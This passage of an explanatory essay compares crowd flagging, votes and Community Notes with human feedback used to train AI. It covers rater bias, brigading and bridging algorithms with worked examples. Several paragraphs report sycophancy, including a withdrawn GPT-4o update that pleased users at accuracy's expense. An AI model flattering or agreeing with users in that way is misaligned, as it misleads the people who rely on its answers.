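# Lessons from crowd flagging systems for distributed human feedback on AI

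## What do flags, upvotes and community notes share with human feedback on AI?

Crowd flagging relies on the users of an online platform to report content that breaks its rules or misleads people. Each report is called a *flag*. Many platforms also let users vote posts up or down, and some let them write short corrections and rate each other's. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also collect judgements from crowds. They pay people to compare answers, count the thumbs and emoji that users leave in a chat, and sometimes consult the public on how a model should behave.

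*Rater* here means anyone who makes these judgements, from a teenager reporting a video to a paid contractor choosing between two AI answers. Platforms ran into the weaknesses of relying on raters before AI developers did. Bloggers were organising mass flagging on YouTube in 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT came out.

### Six ways to ask a crowd

The flag is the simplest of these tools. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) found that reporting tools varied widely across the large social platforms. On Vine, a short-video service that has since closed, users reported a post with one tap and couldn't give a reason or withdraw the report. YouTube let users choose an offence from menus and sub-menus, enter the time in the video where the problem started, and explain it in up to 500 characters. On most sites, a flag only sends the post to an employee or contractor, who deletes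 it, clears it or passes it up to a policy team.

Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion communities, uses votes to rank posts without a reviewer. Each user gets one vote per post, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. Posts with high scores go to the top of the page, but age lowers a post's position, so the newer of two posts with a score of 8 appears higher. Reddit says the most interesting content rises to the top, but the site ranks posts by votes and age.

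*Community Notes* began on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write a corrective note on a post they think is misleading, and X shows it publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. Meta has since built a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note can have at most 500 characters and must link to a source, and a contributor has to submit ten ratings before any of them count. Meta shows the note only when people who have disagreed in the past agree that it helps. Aggregating ratings to reward this kind of agreement, instead of the highest average, is called *bridging*. X publishes the formula it uses.

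Paid comparison is the classic source of feedback on AI. A labeller talks with a model, sees two answers and picks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. Records of these choices are called *preference data*. Ordinary users also supply some of it. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked them to choose, and visitors to the public site Arena compare anonymous models.

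Users can also give simpler feedback through buttons attached to a single answer. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a message to leave a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used those hearts as a training signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, although only about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one.

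In a *public input process*, members of the public state, vote on or rank rules for how an AI model should behave, rather than judging its answers. The rules might cover whether a chatbot should volunteer a view on abortion or when it should decline a medical question. The organiser condenses the results into principles, and the developer decides what to do with them.

### Five steps from a crowd to a decision

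Flags, upvotes, community notes and human feedback on AI all have the same five parts. People see an item, and some of them respond. Their responses can express only certain things. The operator combines the responses, and a decision follows.

| System | Who sees the item | Who responds | What the signal can express | How the operator combines signals | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Users whom the post reaches | Those who object and bother to report | An objection, sometimes with a category | Sorting by category and urgency, then usually human review | The post stays or goes |
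| Upvotes and downvotes | Visitors to the page | Users who care to vote | Up or down | Ups minus downs, with a penalty for age | A position on the page |
| Community Notes | Contributors browsing notes | Contributors who choose to rate | Helpful or not, with optional reasons | Bridging | The note appears or stays hidden |
| Paid comparison | Labellers who receive the pair | The same labellers | Which answer is better, sometimes by how much | A model that predicts the choices | Training |
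| Thumbs and emoji | The one user in the conversation | A small minority | Liked or disliked | A model that predicts the reactions, or a simple rate | Training, or a choice between two versions |
| Public input process | People whom the organiser reaches | Those who take part | Agreement with a statement, or a ranking | Vote counts or bridging | Principles for the model |

The first two steps are easy to overlook because they leave little trace in the data. *Exposure* is the number of people who saw an item and so could have rated it. Fifty flags suggest much wider objection on a video with 500 viewers than on one with 5 million. Even when the number of viewers is known, it is hard to tell why someone did not flag a video. They may approve of it, as Crawford and Gillespie observe, or they may not care or not know that the site expects a report. Some viewers are offended but still think the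 video should stay up.

A missing heart is also ambiguous. Han and colleagues label a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so a correct answer that the user read and used without giving a heart gets the same label as a bad one. Users also give hearts more often in some conversations than others, especially those involving recommendations, personal writing or bonding with the AI, and they often use a heart as a warm goodbye. Paid comparison avoids most of these problems because the developer assigns the pairs of responses and pays for a choice on each, but the preferences collected then depend on whom the developer hires.

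The third step loses more information. Crawford and Gillespie found no flag for a post that is troubling but worth keeping. According to Lambert, even when labellers grade their preference on an eight-point scale, developers have tended to reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

### Where bias, brigading and salience get in

*Rater bias* is a systematic tendency to judge items by something other than the quality in question, such as their political side. It can affect both whether people respond and what they answer. A Facebook user once posted a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders* of two men kissing, chosen because it seemed tame. Several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook took it down. Critics noted that straight kisses went unremarked, and believed users had flagged the image because the people kissing were both men.

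The equivalent with a chatbot is a user who prefers the answer that agrees with them. If enough raters do this, training can produce *sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Lambert lists it among the biases that pass from preference data into the finished model, and suggests that it is hard to keep out because it reflects human habits that a developer would often not think to mention in the labelling instructions.

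*Brigading* is organised voting, flagging or rating by a group that wants to change a result. It works on the second step, by changing who responds. An everyday example is a group chat where somebody posts a link and asks everyone to downvote it. In Operation Smackdown, a larger brigade that Crawford and Gillespie describe, bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim videos on YouTube gave their followers step-by-step instructions for flagging the videos as promoting terrorism, kept playlists of targets and announced the day's video on Twitter. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) cites Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that nearly 2 million inauthentic votes are revoked every day. Those votes come from inauthentic accounts, but a brigade can consist entirely of real people with one vote each, so removing fake accounts does not stop it.

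*Salience* is how strongly an item, or a feature of it, draws attention, regardless of its importance or quality. It first affects what people see. Meta orders the feed in which contributors rate notes partly by how recent and how viral the underlying post is. Suppose two notes arrive on the same morning, one on a rumour about a singer and one on a false claim about a town's tap water. If the rumour has spread further, its note tends to reach raters sooner. This is a sensible way to get timely notes onto widely read posts, but it also means that attention influences which notes the crowd rates at all.

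Salience also affects how raters judge an item once they are looking at it. The opening words of an AI answer can influence a rater's choice disproportionately, which researchers call prefix bias, and length and formatting influence raters too. Other people's ratings can also draw a rater's attention. *Herding* is the shift in a person's rating that comes from seeing how others rated, and a visible running score is enough to make it possible.

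### How comparisons train a model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the main method for turning preference data into changes in a model. In outline it goes like this:

1. The developer starts with a raw language model, which merely continues whatever text it receives, and trains it on examples of questions with good answers until it can hold up its end of a conversation.
2. Raters compare answers. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and puts out a single number, a prediction of how well people would rate that answer.
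3. The first model writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step can run without people because the reward model stands in for them, even on questions that no rater saw. Lambert warns that training too hard against such a proxy goes wrong, so developers limit how far the model being trained may drift from its starting point.

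One of Lambert's examples shows what the scores do. A user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise a few times and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. Say the reward model gives the warm reply a score of 2 and the blunt reply a score of 1. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

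P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With a difference of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, so the formula predicts that the warm reply wins 1/1.368, or about 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

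In training, the developer does the calculation in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 raters pick the warm reply, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1. The formula doesn't include the reasons for their choices, so the difference is the same whether they found the reply more useful or simply enjoyed the sympathy.

Thumbs and hearts need a slightly different set-up because there is no second answer to compare. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million single messages to predict the chance that a message would get a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers raised the share of hearted messages to 10% of the training examples.

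### When more raters help

The usual argument for asking a crowd is that averaging cancels out individual mistakes. This holds only if the mistakes are independent, meaning that you can't predict one rater's error from another's.

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and each rater misses by about 2 points, some too high and some too low, with no common pattern. The typical error of the average is 2 divided by the square root of the number of raters, which is 0.2 points for 100 raters and 0.02 for 10,000. If the answer also flatters its readers, so that every rater adds one point, the average will be near 7, give or take 0.2 with 100 raters or 0.02 with 10,000. The extra 9,900 raters remove nearly all of the independent error but none of the shared error, so the average looks very precise even though it is still about one point too high.

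Herding and brigading do damage by turning independent errors into shared ones. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a post correctly. If they judge separately, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first voter, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one person alone. Bridging relies on the same reasoning. People who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence than the same number of votes from one side. Bridging doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make, and favoring flattering AI responses may well be one of them.

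### One post or every answer

A platform's crowd decides about one post at a time, and the platform can usually undo the decision. Facebook restored the *EastEnders* picture and apologised. A published note on Meta's apps does not hide the post, and for two weeks further ratings can still remove the note.

Feedback used in training spreads much further. A heart on one message slightly changes the scores of a reward model, and those scores shape a language model that answers everyone, including people who have never given feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines user reactions with rewards for answers that are correct, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour. It uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train models and to compare versions before release. The balance between these signals can still go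 wrong for all users at once, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged that people had by then begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a great many of them were depending on the same system.

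## What does a user flag measure?

A flag shows that one account objected to one post. Platforms usually infer from it that the post breaks a rule or that the community doesn't want it there. Whether they are right depends on who saw the post and why some of those people objected.

### A vocabulary of complaint

Crawford and Gillespie call the flag a narrow "vocabulary of complaint". Users can't show how strongly they object, so someone mildly irritated by a video sends the same signal as someone frightened by it. A menu of offences adds some detail, but the platform decides what goes on it. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, users could only report that a photo's owner had given it the wrong rating, for example "safe" instead of "restricted". They couldn't use a flag to ask for the photo's removal. Flags also give users no way to object to the rule itself.

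Flags also hide the flagger's motive, so an insincere flag looks like a sincere complaint. Crawford and Gillespie describe people flagging friends as a prank, professional competitors to gain an edge, and other users in revenge for a quarrel that started elsewhere.

This vagueness can suit the platform. A company that removes a post can point to the flags and present the removal as the community's wish. If it would rather keep the post, it can dismiss the same flags. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman whom military police shot during the 2009 protests. The video was graphic enough to break the rules on violence, but YouTube considered it newsworthy. YouTube also removed a British health service film about teenage pregnancy after users flagged it, then restored it on learning where it came from. Both final decisions are easy to defend, but neither followed from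 the number of flags. Crawford and Gillespie drew on interfaces and public controversies rather than measurements, so their essay leaves open how often flags mislead in practice.

### What flaggers have in mind

For *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), Zhang, Montague and Jhaver interviewed 25 people who had flagged at least one post in the previous month. They prioritized people from groups that face more abuse online, such as Black and LGBTQ+ users. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of motives for flagging than of how common each one is.

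Most participants relied on their own sense of right and wrong when deciding what to flag. Few had consulted the platform's rules, and participants picked whichever category came closest to what bothered them. More than half thought every user had a duty to flag, and one compared it to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Friends also asked each other to flag posts. Most participants said they looked at the post and made up their own minds, but one admitted, "I might flag the post without even checking it". If two people flag a post because they trust the same friend, both flags reflect that friend's judgement.

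What people expect the platform to do also affects what they flag. One participant thought a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying should come down, but she didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Another had learned to "pick and choose" because the platforms ignored so many reports. A platform that neglects one kind of complaint may therefore receive fewer complaints of that kind, and the drop could look like an improvement.

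Participants had different ideas of what happens after someone flags a post. Some believed that software removed flagged posts automatically, while others pictured staff investigating each one. Several thought that more flags made removal more likely. One of them would "like" an offensive post in the hope that it would go viral, collect more flags and force the platform to act. Anyone analysing that platform's data would count the like as approval.

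### Counting flags and counting viewers

Even sincere flags can mislead when a platform adds them up. *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (Coscia and Rossi, 2020) studied links that Italians shared widely on Facebook between January 2017 and June 2018, and counted how many from each website Facebook had sent to outside fact-checkers. Facebook's software had already filtered the users' reports, so these counts are not raw flags. Nine of the ten most reported sites were major newspapers and news sites, and the tenth was satirical. The fact-checkers judged the reported stories from all nine news outlets to be true.

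Exposure may be part of the explanation. Suppose source A gets 1,000,000 views and 1,000 flags (0.1% of views), while source B gets 10,000 views and 200 flags (2%). A looks five times as bad as B by raw count, even though people flag B at twenty times the rate.

The Italian figures change in the same way. Coscia and Rossi measured each site's popularity by its page views per million, from the web-traffic service Alexa. Dividing reports by traffic gives a rough rate:

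| Site | Reports | Traffic | Reports per unit of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| la Repubblica | 270 | 54 | 5.0 |
| Corriere della Sera | 83 | 30 | 2.8 |
| Il Messaggero | 34 | 2 | 17.0 |
| Lercio (satire) | 29 | 3 | 9.7 |
| TGcom24 | 28 | 28 | 1.0 |

Popular sites attracted fewer reports relative to their traffic than small ones did. On the curve that Coscia and Rossi fitted to their data, a site with ten times the traffic has only about 1.6 times the reports. La Repubblica, for example, has by far the most reports but ranks only sixth of the ten sites in reports per view.

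The rate doesn't identify bad journalism either. Il Messaggero, which ranks first, is a national newspaper whose flagged stories were true. Website visits are also a poor substitute for views on Facebook. Coscia and Rossi doubt that correcting for popularity would work, because reputable sites still ranked highest after Facebook applied a filter designed to remove false alarms. Their doubt is reasonable, but they did not test a flag rate.

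Rates can mislead too. One flag in 50 views is also 2%, but with so few views the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to above 10%. The rate also depends on the audience. Suppose 10% of a source's political opponents flag it and none of its supporters do. The flag rate is then 2% if opponents make up a fifth of the audience, and 0.1% if they make up a hundredth. These are the rates of sources B and A above, so a difference in audience could account for the whole gap between them.

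### A simulation of partisan flagging

Coscia and Rossi suspected that people flag for political reasons, letting falsehoods from their own side pass and flagging accurate news they dislike. To see whether this could produce the Italian pattern, they built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many artificial individuals follow simple rules.

The model has about 16,000 users and a set of news sources. Each user and source has a political position between −1 and 1, and most are near the middle. A few sources have thousands of followers, but most have one. Coscia and Rossi set a source's truthfulness to 1 minus its political distance from the centre, give or take 0.05. Users follow sources with similar politics and mostly have like-minded friends.

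Whenever a user sees a story, the model calculates how unacceptable it is to that user. With *t* for the story's truthfulness and *d* for the political distance between user and source, the formula simplifies to:

unacceptability = d / (t + d)

A user flags a story if its unacceptability score is above one threshold, shares it with friends if the score is below a second, lower threshold, and does nothing if the score is in between. For their main results, Coscia and Rossi set the flagging threshold at 0.3 and the sharing threshold at 0.08. With these thresholds, a user at position 0.5 flags a neutral, fully truthful story, because its score is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Suppose another story comes from a source at 0.6 and has a truthfulness of only 0.4. A user who is also at 0.6 shares it, because the distance between them is zero and so the score is zero. A user at 0.5 scores it 0.2 and does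 nothing. A moderate at position 0 would score it 0.6 and flag it, but probably never sees it.

The moderate doesn't see the story because accurate stories spread further. Under these settings, users share the neutral story if they are within about 0.09 of its position, but the partisan one only if they are within about 0.03. Mainstream news therefore spreads through chains of friends to people who dislike it, while partisan stories mostly stay among people who agree with them.

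Coscia and Rossi ran the model 50 times for each setting and averaged the results. With flagging thresholds up to 0.3, where the model best matched the Italian data, most flags went to neutral, truthful stories and came mainly from users at the political extremes. At 0.4 and above this no longer held, but the match with the data was poor. Flagging became better at finding false stories when the researchers spread political views randomly through the friendship network. In a version without politics, where users flagged a story only if it was insufficiently truthful, flags went to the least truthful sources, but the relationship between popularity and flags was much further from the real one.

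The simulation shows that selective flagging and like-minded friendships are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they produced it on Facebook. The researchers chose the thresholds by comparing the model's popularity curve with the real one, so the match on that curve is not independent confirmation. The rival version was also a weak comparison, because its users all judge truth perfectly and identically, while real users could be honest and still make mistakes. The political result depends heavily on the rule that people close to a source's position don't flag its stories, however false they are. That rule can be tested on real people.

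### Partisans who flag accurately

Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) did something close to that in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, testing whether partisan motives compete with the wish to be accurate or operate independently of it. If the two compete, the most partisan people should be the worst at telling true stories from false ones. If they are independent, both give people a reason to flag the other side's falsehoods, and strong partisans could flag more without becoming less accurate.

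The researchers showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that were false or misleading and explain each flag in writing. Twenty headlines were about entertainment. The other 60 were political, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Democrats and Republicans.

Participants most often flagged false headlines that favoured the other party. Compared with those headlines, the odds of being flagged were 79% as high for false headlines that favoured the participant's own party and 21% as high for true headlines that favoured the other party. In this setting, whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than which party it favoured.

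Martel and colleagues then split participants in half by political motivation, a score that combined dislike of the other party, strength of views on the issues and political knowledge. The less motivated half wrote 5,305 flags, of which 61.5% were on false headlines. The more motivated half wrote 10,259, of which 77% were on false headlines. Random flagging would have put 37.5% of flags on false headlines, since 30 of the 80 headlines were false. The more motivated half also showed more political bias in what they flagged. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at dislike of the other party, which suggests that political knowledge alone does not explain the better accuracy.

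The researchers told participants to look for falsehoods and chose which posts to show them. People on a real platform choose what to read and flag, so the team also analysed the first five months of Community Notes, in 2021, when contributors marked tweets as misleading and explained why. Of the 4,025 people accepted into the programme, 74% never wrote a note. Professional fact-checkers assessed 461 of the tweets and agreed with 79.4% of the notes that called them misleading. Politically extreme contributors wrote about twice as many of these notes as moderate contributors, with almost the same accuracy (78.9% against 79.1%).

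These contributors' choice of targets was much more lopsided than the survey participants'. About 83% of their notes were on tweets that favoured the other side, and only 12% were on false tweets that favoured their own. The data do not show which tweets they saw but did not write notes on, so they may have protected their own side or come across fewer of its falsehoods. Either way, flags can be individually accurate and still give a distorted picture together. If most flaggers lean left, for example, a platform will hear about more of the right's falsehoods than the left's.

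The two studies are observational, since Martel and colleagues did not experimentally change how partisan people were. They studied only Americans, and about three-quarters of the headlines and of the tweets that the fact-checkers assessed were political.

### Fast reports and missing ones

In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) analysed 10 million abuse reports from Yahoo Answers, a site where people posted questions for strangers to answer. Users reported things like spam, insults and rants, and staff checked each report before deleting anything. Users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes of appearing, and 97% of the posts that staff deleted after a report were gone the same day.

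The researchers concluded that a reported post very probably did break the rules. They based this on a strong correlation between the number of reports each person filed and the number that staff upheld. The correlation was 0.80 for reports on questions and 0.92 for reports on answers, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't measure the share of reports that were valid, because the correlation would also be perfect if staff upheld exactly half of each person's reports. The figures do suggest that few heavy reporters filed mostly false complaints, even though the site set no limit on reports and did not punish wrong ones.

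The ten-minute figure also leaves out bad posts that nobody reported. About 40% of the users Yahoo suspended had never received a flag, so having no flags was weak evidence of good behaviour.

Kayes and colleagues found that raw flag counts were unfair to busy users, who collected more flags partly because they posted more. They estimated how many valid flags a person with a given number of posts would normally receive, and subtracted that from the actual number. This adjustment helped, even though it used posts instead of views. Yahoo had suspended 64% to 65% of the top 1% of users by adjusted score, compared with 52% to 54% of the top 1% by raw flags.

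### What platforms publish about reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish figures on their moderation. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the error rate of automated moderation among the required figures, but for notices from users it lists only the number received.

Platforms published their first transparency reports in a common format in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports with the EU database in which platforms must log their decisions. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions following ordinary notices of illegal content but logged 1,755,538 in the database. X reported 388,095 and logged none. Facebook's two figures, 155,213 and 186,213, were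 much closer. Even matching figures wouldn't show how accurate users are, because they count the actions taken and leave out notices that led to no action.

Some companies publish the number of user reports alongside the number of actions they took. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), a transparency report from a local chat app, lists 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia over six months, and 475,876 enforcements. These figures don't show that 70% of the reports were accurate, because several people can report one post, and Jodel's enforcements include measures against accounts as well as removals. Duplicate reports are common on TikTok, where 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech concerned only 30,128 separate items, according to Social Media Today.

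The clearest outcome figures come from *trusted flaggers*, expert organisations whose notices platforms must handle first under the Act. Better Internet for Kids reports that one of them, the French organisation Point de Contact, sent 29,640 notices in 2025. Platforms removed 97% of the content, and 99.88% of the child protection material. Another French trusted flagger, e-Enfance (2026), found that Snapchat removed 43% of the content in its reports, YouTube 34.5%, Facebook 30% and X only about a quarter. A difference in skill at recognising violations seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because removal rates also depend on what kind of content an organisation reports and how willing the platform is to act.

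### When a flag is good evidence

What a flag measures depends heavily on the kind of content. One participant in *There is literally zero funding* (2026), an interview study of trusted flaggers, reported "a very high success rate", partly because copyright and trademark violations are, in the participant's view, more black and white than political content. A reviewer can compare a pirated film with the original, and the flagger's politics hardly matter. Whether a joke about immigrants is hateful depends much more on who is judging.

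A user's flag is better evidence that someone should look at a post than of what they will find, because even users who are right to object may name the wrong offence. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, received 16 user reports of terrorist content in the first half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report Update* (2025). It suspended the content in 75% of these cases, but for other reasons, usually violence, and found no grounds to act in the remaining 25%.

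Once a reviewer confirms a violation, the flagger's motive no longer matters for that post. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that confirmed reports also set a minimum for how much a platform has missed. Suppose staff uphold reports on 10,000 different posts that the platform had left up, applying the same rule to the same evidence. If at most 5% of those decisions are wrong, the platform missed at least 9,500 violations, however biased the reporters were. The true total could be 9,500 or a million, because nobody knows how many violations went unreported.

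Flags are therefore most reliable for finding obvious violations of clear rules, where a reviewer can check each one. A platform can review 1,000 flags on source A and remove whatever breaks the rules without knowing how many people saw the content. To judge whether source A is worse than source B, it also needs view counts for both, some idea of who the viewers were, and reason to believe that no organised group sent the flags.

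## How does Community Notes correct for partisan raters, and how well does it work?

Community Notes relies on its contributors' ratings to decide which notes the public sees, but those contributors have political sides too.

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) used its public data to study how contributors judged whether a tweet was misleading and whether another contributor's note was helpful. Contributors were more likely to write a critical note when the tweet came from the other political side, and more likely to rate a note unhelpful when its writer was on the other side. The politics of the people involved predicted both judgements far better than the content did.

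The contributors may still have been right about the tweets. Fact-checkers found 86% of 57 contributor-flagged tweets misleading. With so few tweets, the true share could plausibly be from about 75% to 93%, but even 75% would mean that most flags were sound. This fits Martel and colleagues' later results from a larger sample.

Partisan rating does more damage. If a platform simply counts helpful votes, the side that turns out more raters can get a weak note approved or a strong one rejected. X addressed this with bridging, which favors notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful.

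### How the algorithm scores a note

A contributor can rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula that predicts each of these ratings:

predicted rating = global mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

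The global mean is the same for every rating. On X's full data it is 0.17, well below the average rating of about 0.6, because the other terms make up the difference. Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. A note's helpfulness, the term that matters most to X, is the part of its ratings that neither rater leniency nor political agreement can explain.

Viewpoint scores can be positive or negative, and it doesn't matter which political side is positive. If a rater is at 0.8 and a note is at 0.5, their product adds 0.4 to the predicted rating. For a rater at −0.8, the same note's score lowers the predicted rating by 0.4.

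The algorithm infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without X asking how they vote. It gives each contributor a number. People who keep rating the same notes the same way get similar numbers, and people who keep disagreeing get numbers with opposite signs. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared these numbers with separate data on political positions in 13 countries. According to Truong and colleagues, that work suggests a single number may be enough to capture a country's main political divide.

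To find all these values, the computer starts with rough guesses, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts every value slightly to make the errors smaller. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking much. The errors count as squares, so one large miss costs more than several small ones. The algorithm also adds a penalty for every value that is far from zero:

0.15 × (mean² + leniency² + helpfulness²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)

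X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Two notes with the same number of votes

Suppose two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 Helpful and four Not Helpful. Raters on side A all have a viewpoint of +0.8, and raters on side B all have a viewpoint of −0.8.

| | Helpful ratings from side A | Helpful ratings from side B | Total |
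|---|---|---|---|
| Note one | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Note two | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 16 of 20 |

A simple vote count can't separate them. To see what the formula does, leave out the penalties and leniency, and use the global mean of 0.17. Call the note's helpfulness *h* and its viewpoint *v*. The best fit makes the predicted rating on each side equal to that side's average. For note one, both averages are 0.8:

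- side A: 0.17 + h + 0.8v = 0.8
- side B: 0.17 + h − 0.8v = 0.8

Both equations can hold only if *v* is 0, which makes *h* 0.63. X publishes the note.

For note two, side A's average is 1 and side B's is 0:

- side A: 0.17 + h + 0.8v = 1
- side B: 0.17 + h − 0.8v = 0

Adding the equations gives 0.34 + 2h = 1, so *h* is 0.33. Subtracting them gives 1.6v = 1, so *v* is 0.625. The note fails both tests, so X doesn't publish it.

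In this simplified version, the algorithm weights the two sides equally, however many raters each has. Note two has an 80% approval rate overall, but the average of the two sides' approval rates is 50%. Twelve more approving raters from side A would not change its score.

A note can pass without majority support on both sides. With these numbers, it passes if the average of the two approval rates is above 57% and the gap between them is less than 80 percentage points. A note that 90% of side A and 30% of side B find helpful would get a helpfulness of 0.43 and a viewpoint of 0.375, so X would publish it. A note that 55% of each side find helpful would get a helpfulness of 0.38 and stay hidden. The penalties and leniency change the exact figures on X, but strong support on one side can still make up for some dislike on the other.

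### Why helpfulness has the larger penalty

The algorithm often has to score a note before the other side has rated it. Suppose the only ratings come from 20 people with viewpoint scores of +0.8, who all call the note helpful. Their ratings are 0.83 above the global mean. The note may be very helpful or may just suit their politics, and these ratings fit both explanations equally well.

The penalties determine how the model divides the ratings between the note's helpfulness and its viewpoint. If we hold the mean and the raters' viewpoints fixed and again ignore leniency, the best fit with penalties of 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.03 on viewpoint is a helpfulness of about 0.20 and a viewpoint of about 0.79, so the note stays hidden. If the two penalties were equal, the estimates would be about 0.51 and 0.40, and X would publish a note that only one side had seen.

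*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) describes the fivefold difference in the same way: the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoints as far as it can, so a high helpfulness score means that people with different viewpoints liked the note. The drawback is that a good note also stays hidden until enough people on the other side rate it, a tradeoff Twitter's developers chose deliberately. *Community Notes by X*, a commentary on the system, quotes their original paper as valuing precision over recall, meaning they would rather miss good notes than publish bad ones.

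### Who gets a say

X scores notes in two rounds. After the first, it drops raters with a poor record and runs the calculation again. The rules are in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's documentation. A rater needs at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66, where the score is:

(ratings that matched the note's final status − 10 × helpful ratings on extremely abusive notes) / all valid ratings

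A rater with 30 valid ratings, 24 of which matched the outcome, scores 0.80, and the second round keeps their ratings. If that rater had also rated one extremely abusive note as helpful, the score would fall to 14/30, or about 0.47, and the second round would exclude all their ratings. People who write notes also need a good writing record before their ratings count.

A valid rating normally has to come within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note has a status. Otherwise raters could improve their scores by rating old notes to match the known result. The score counts only notes that ended up Helpful or Not Helpful, which excludes notes on which raters failed to agree.

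Because the filter doesn't account for why a rater disagreed with the final result, a careful rater who often holds an unpopular view can have the same low score as a careless one, and X then ignores both. This is a drawback in a system that depends on disagreement, although it may be a small one. When Truong and colleagues switched the filter off in simulations with only honest raters, the pattern of errors hardly changed.

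### What X has added since

Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a March 2025 revision of the documentation, describes a larger system built around the formula, with several versions of the model running side by side. The Core model covers places where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and an Expansion model covers newer ones. Separate models score notes on particular topics. These topic models skip the filter on raters because they have fewer ratings to work with and the filter tends to remove too many of them.

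Raters can also say what is wrong with a note, for example by marking it "Incorrect". If this mark is common among raters the model predicted would not use it, X requires a higher score before showing the note, and blocks it completely if the signal is strong enough. This lets X catch a note that is wrong but popular across sides, provided that some of these raters notice the mistake.

The same revision added a bridging rule for notes that both sides rate poorly. X marks a note Not Helpful if each side's average rating is 0.4 or less, the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less, and at least three people on each side have rated it. A note with averages of 0.35 and 0.20 would meet both rating limits, but one with 0.70 and 0 wouldn't, because one side likes it.

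X continues to change the system. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that X began piloting a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. This is apparently the "Gaussian Model", which Community Notes has described as a way to show many more helpful notes, initially to a random test group. X has also added a check that compares a promising note's score with its score among randomly chosen raters. Social Media Today reports that X discounts ratings from contributors who seem to be coordinating.

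Meta and TikTok use the same core algorithm, but Truong and colleagues had to test X's version because the other two companies don't give outsiders access to their code or data.

### Honest raters in a simulation

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a note on X, so it is hard to measure how often the algorithm gets it wrong. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then generated ratings from these values with some randomness. They ran X's published code on the ratings and compared its decisions with those it would have made using the true values.

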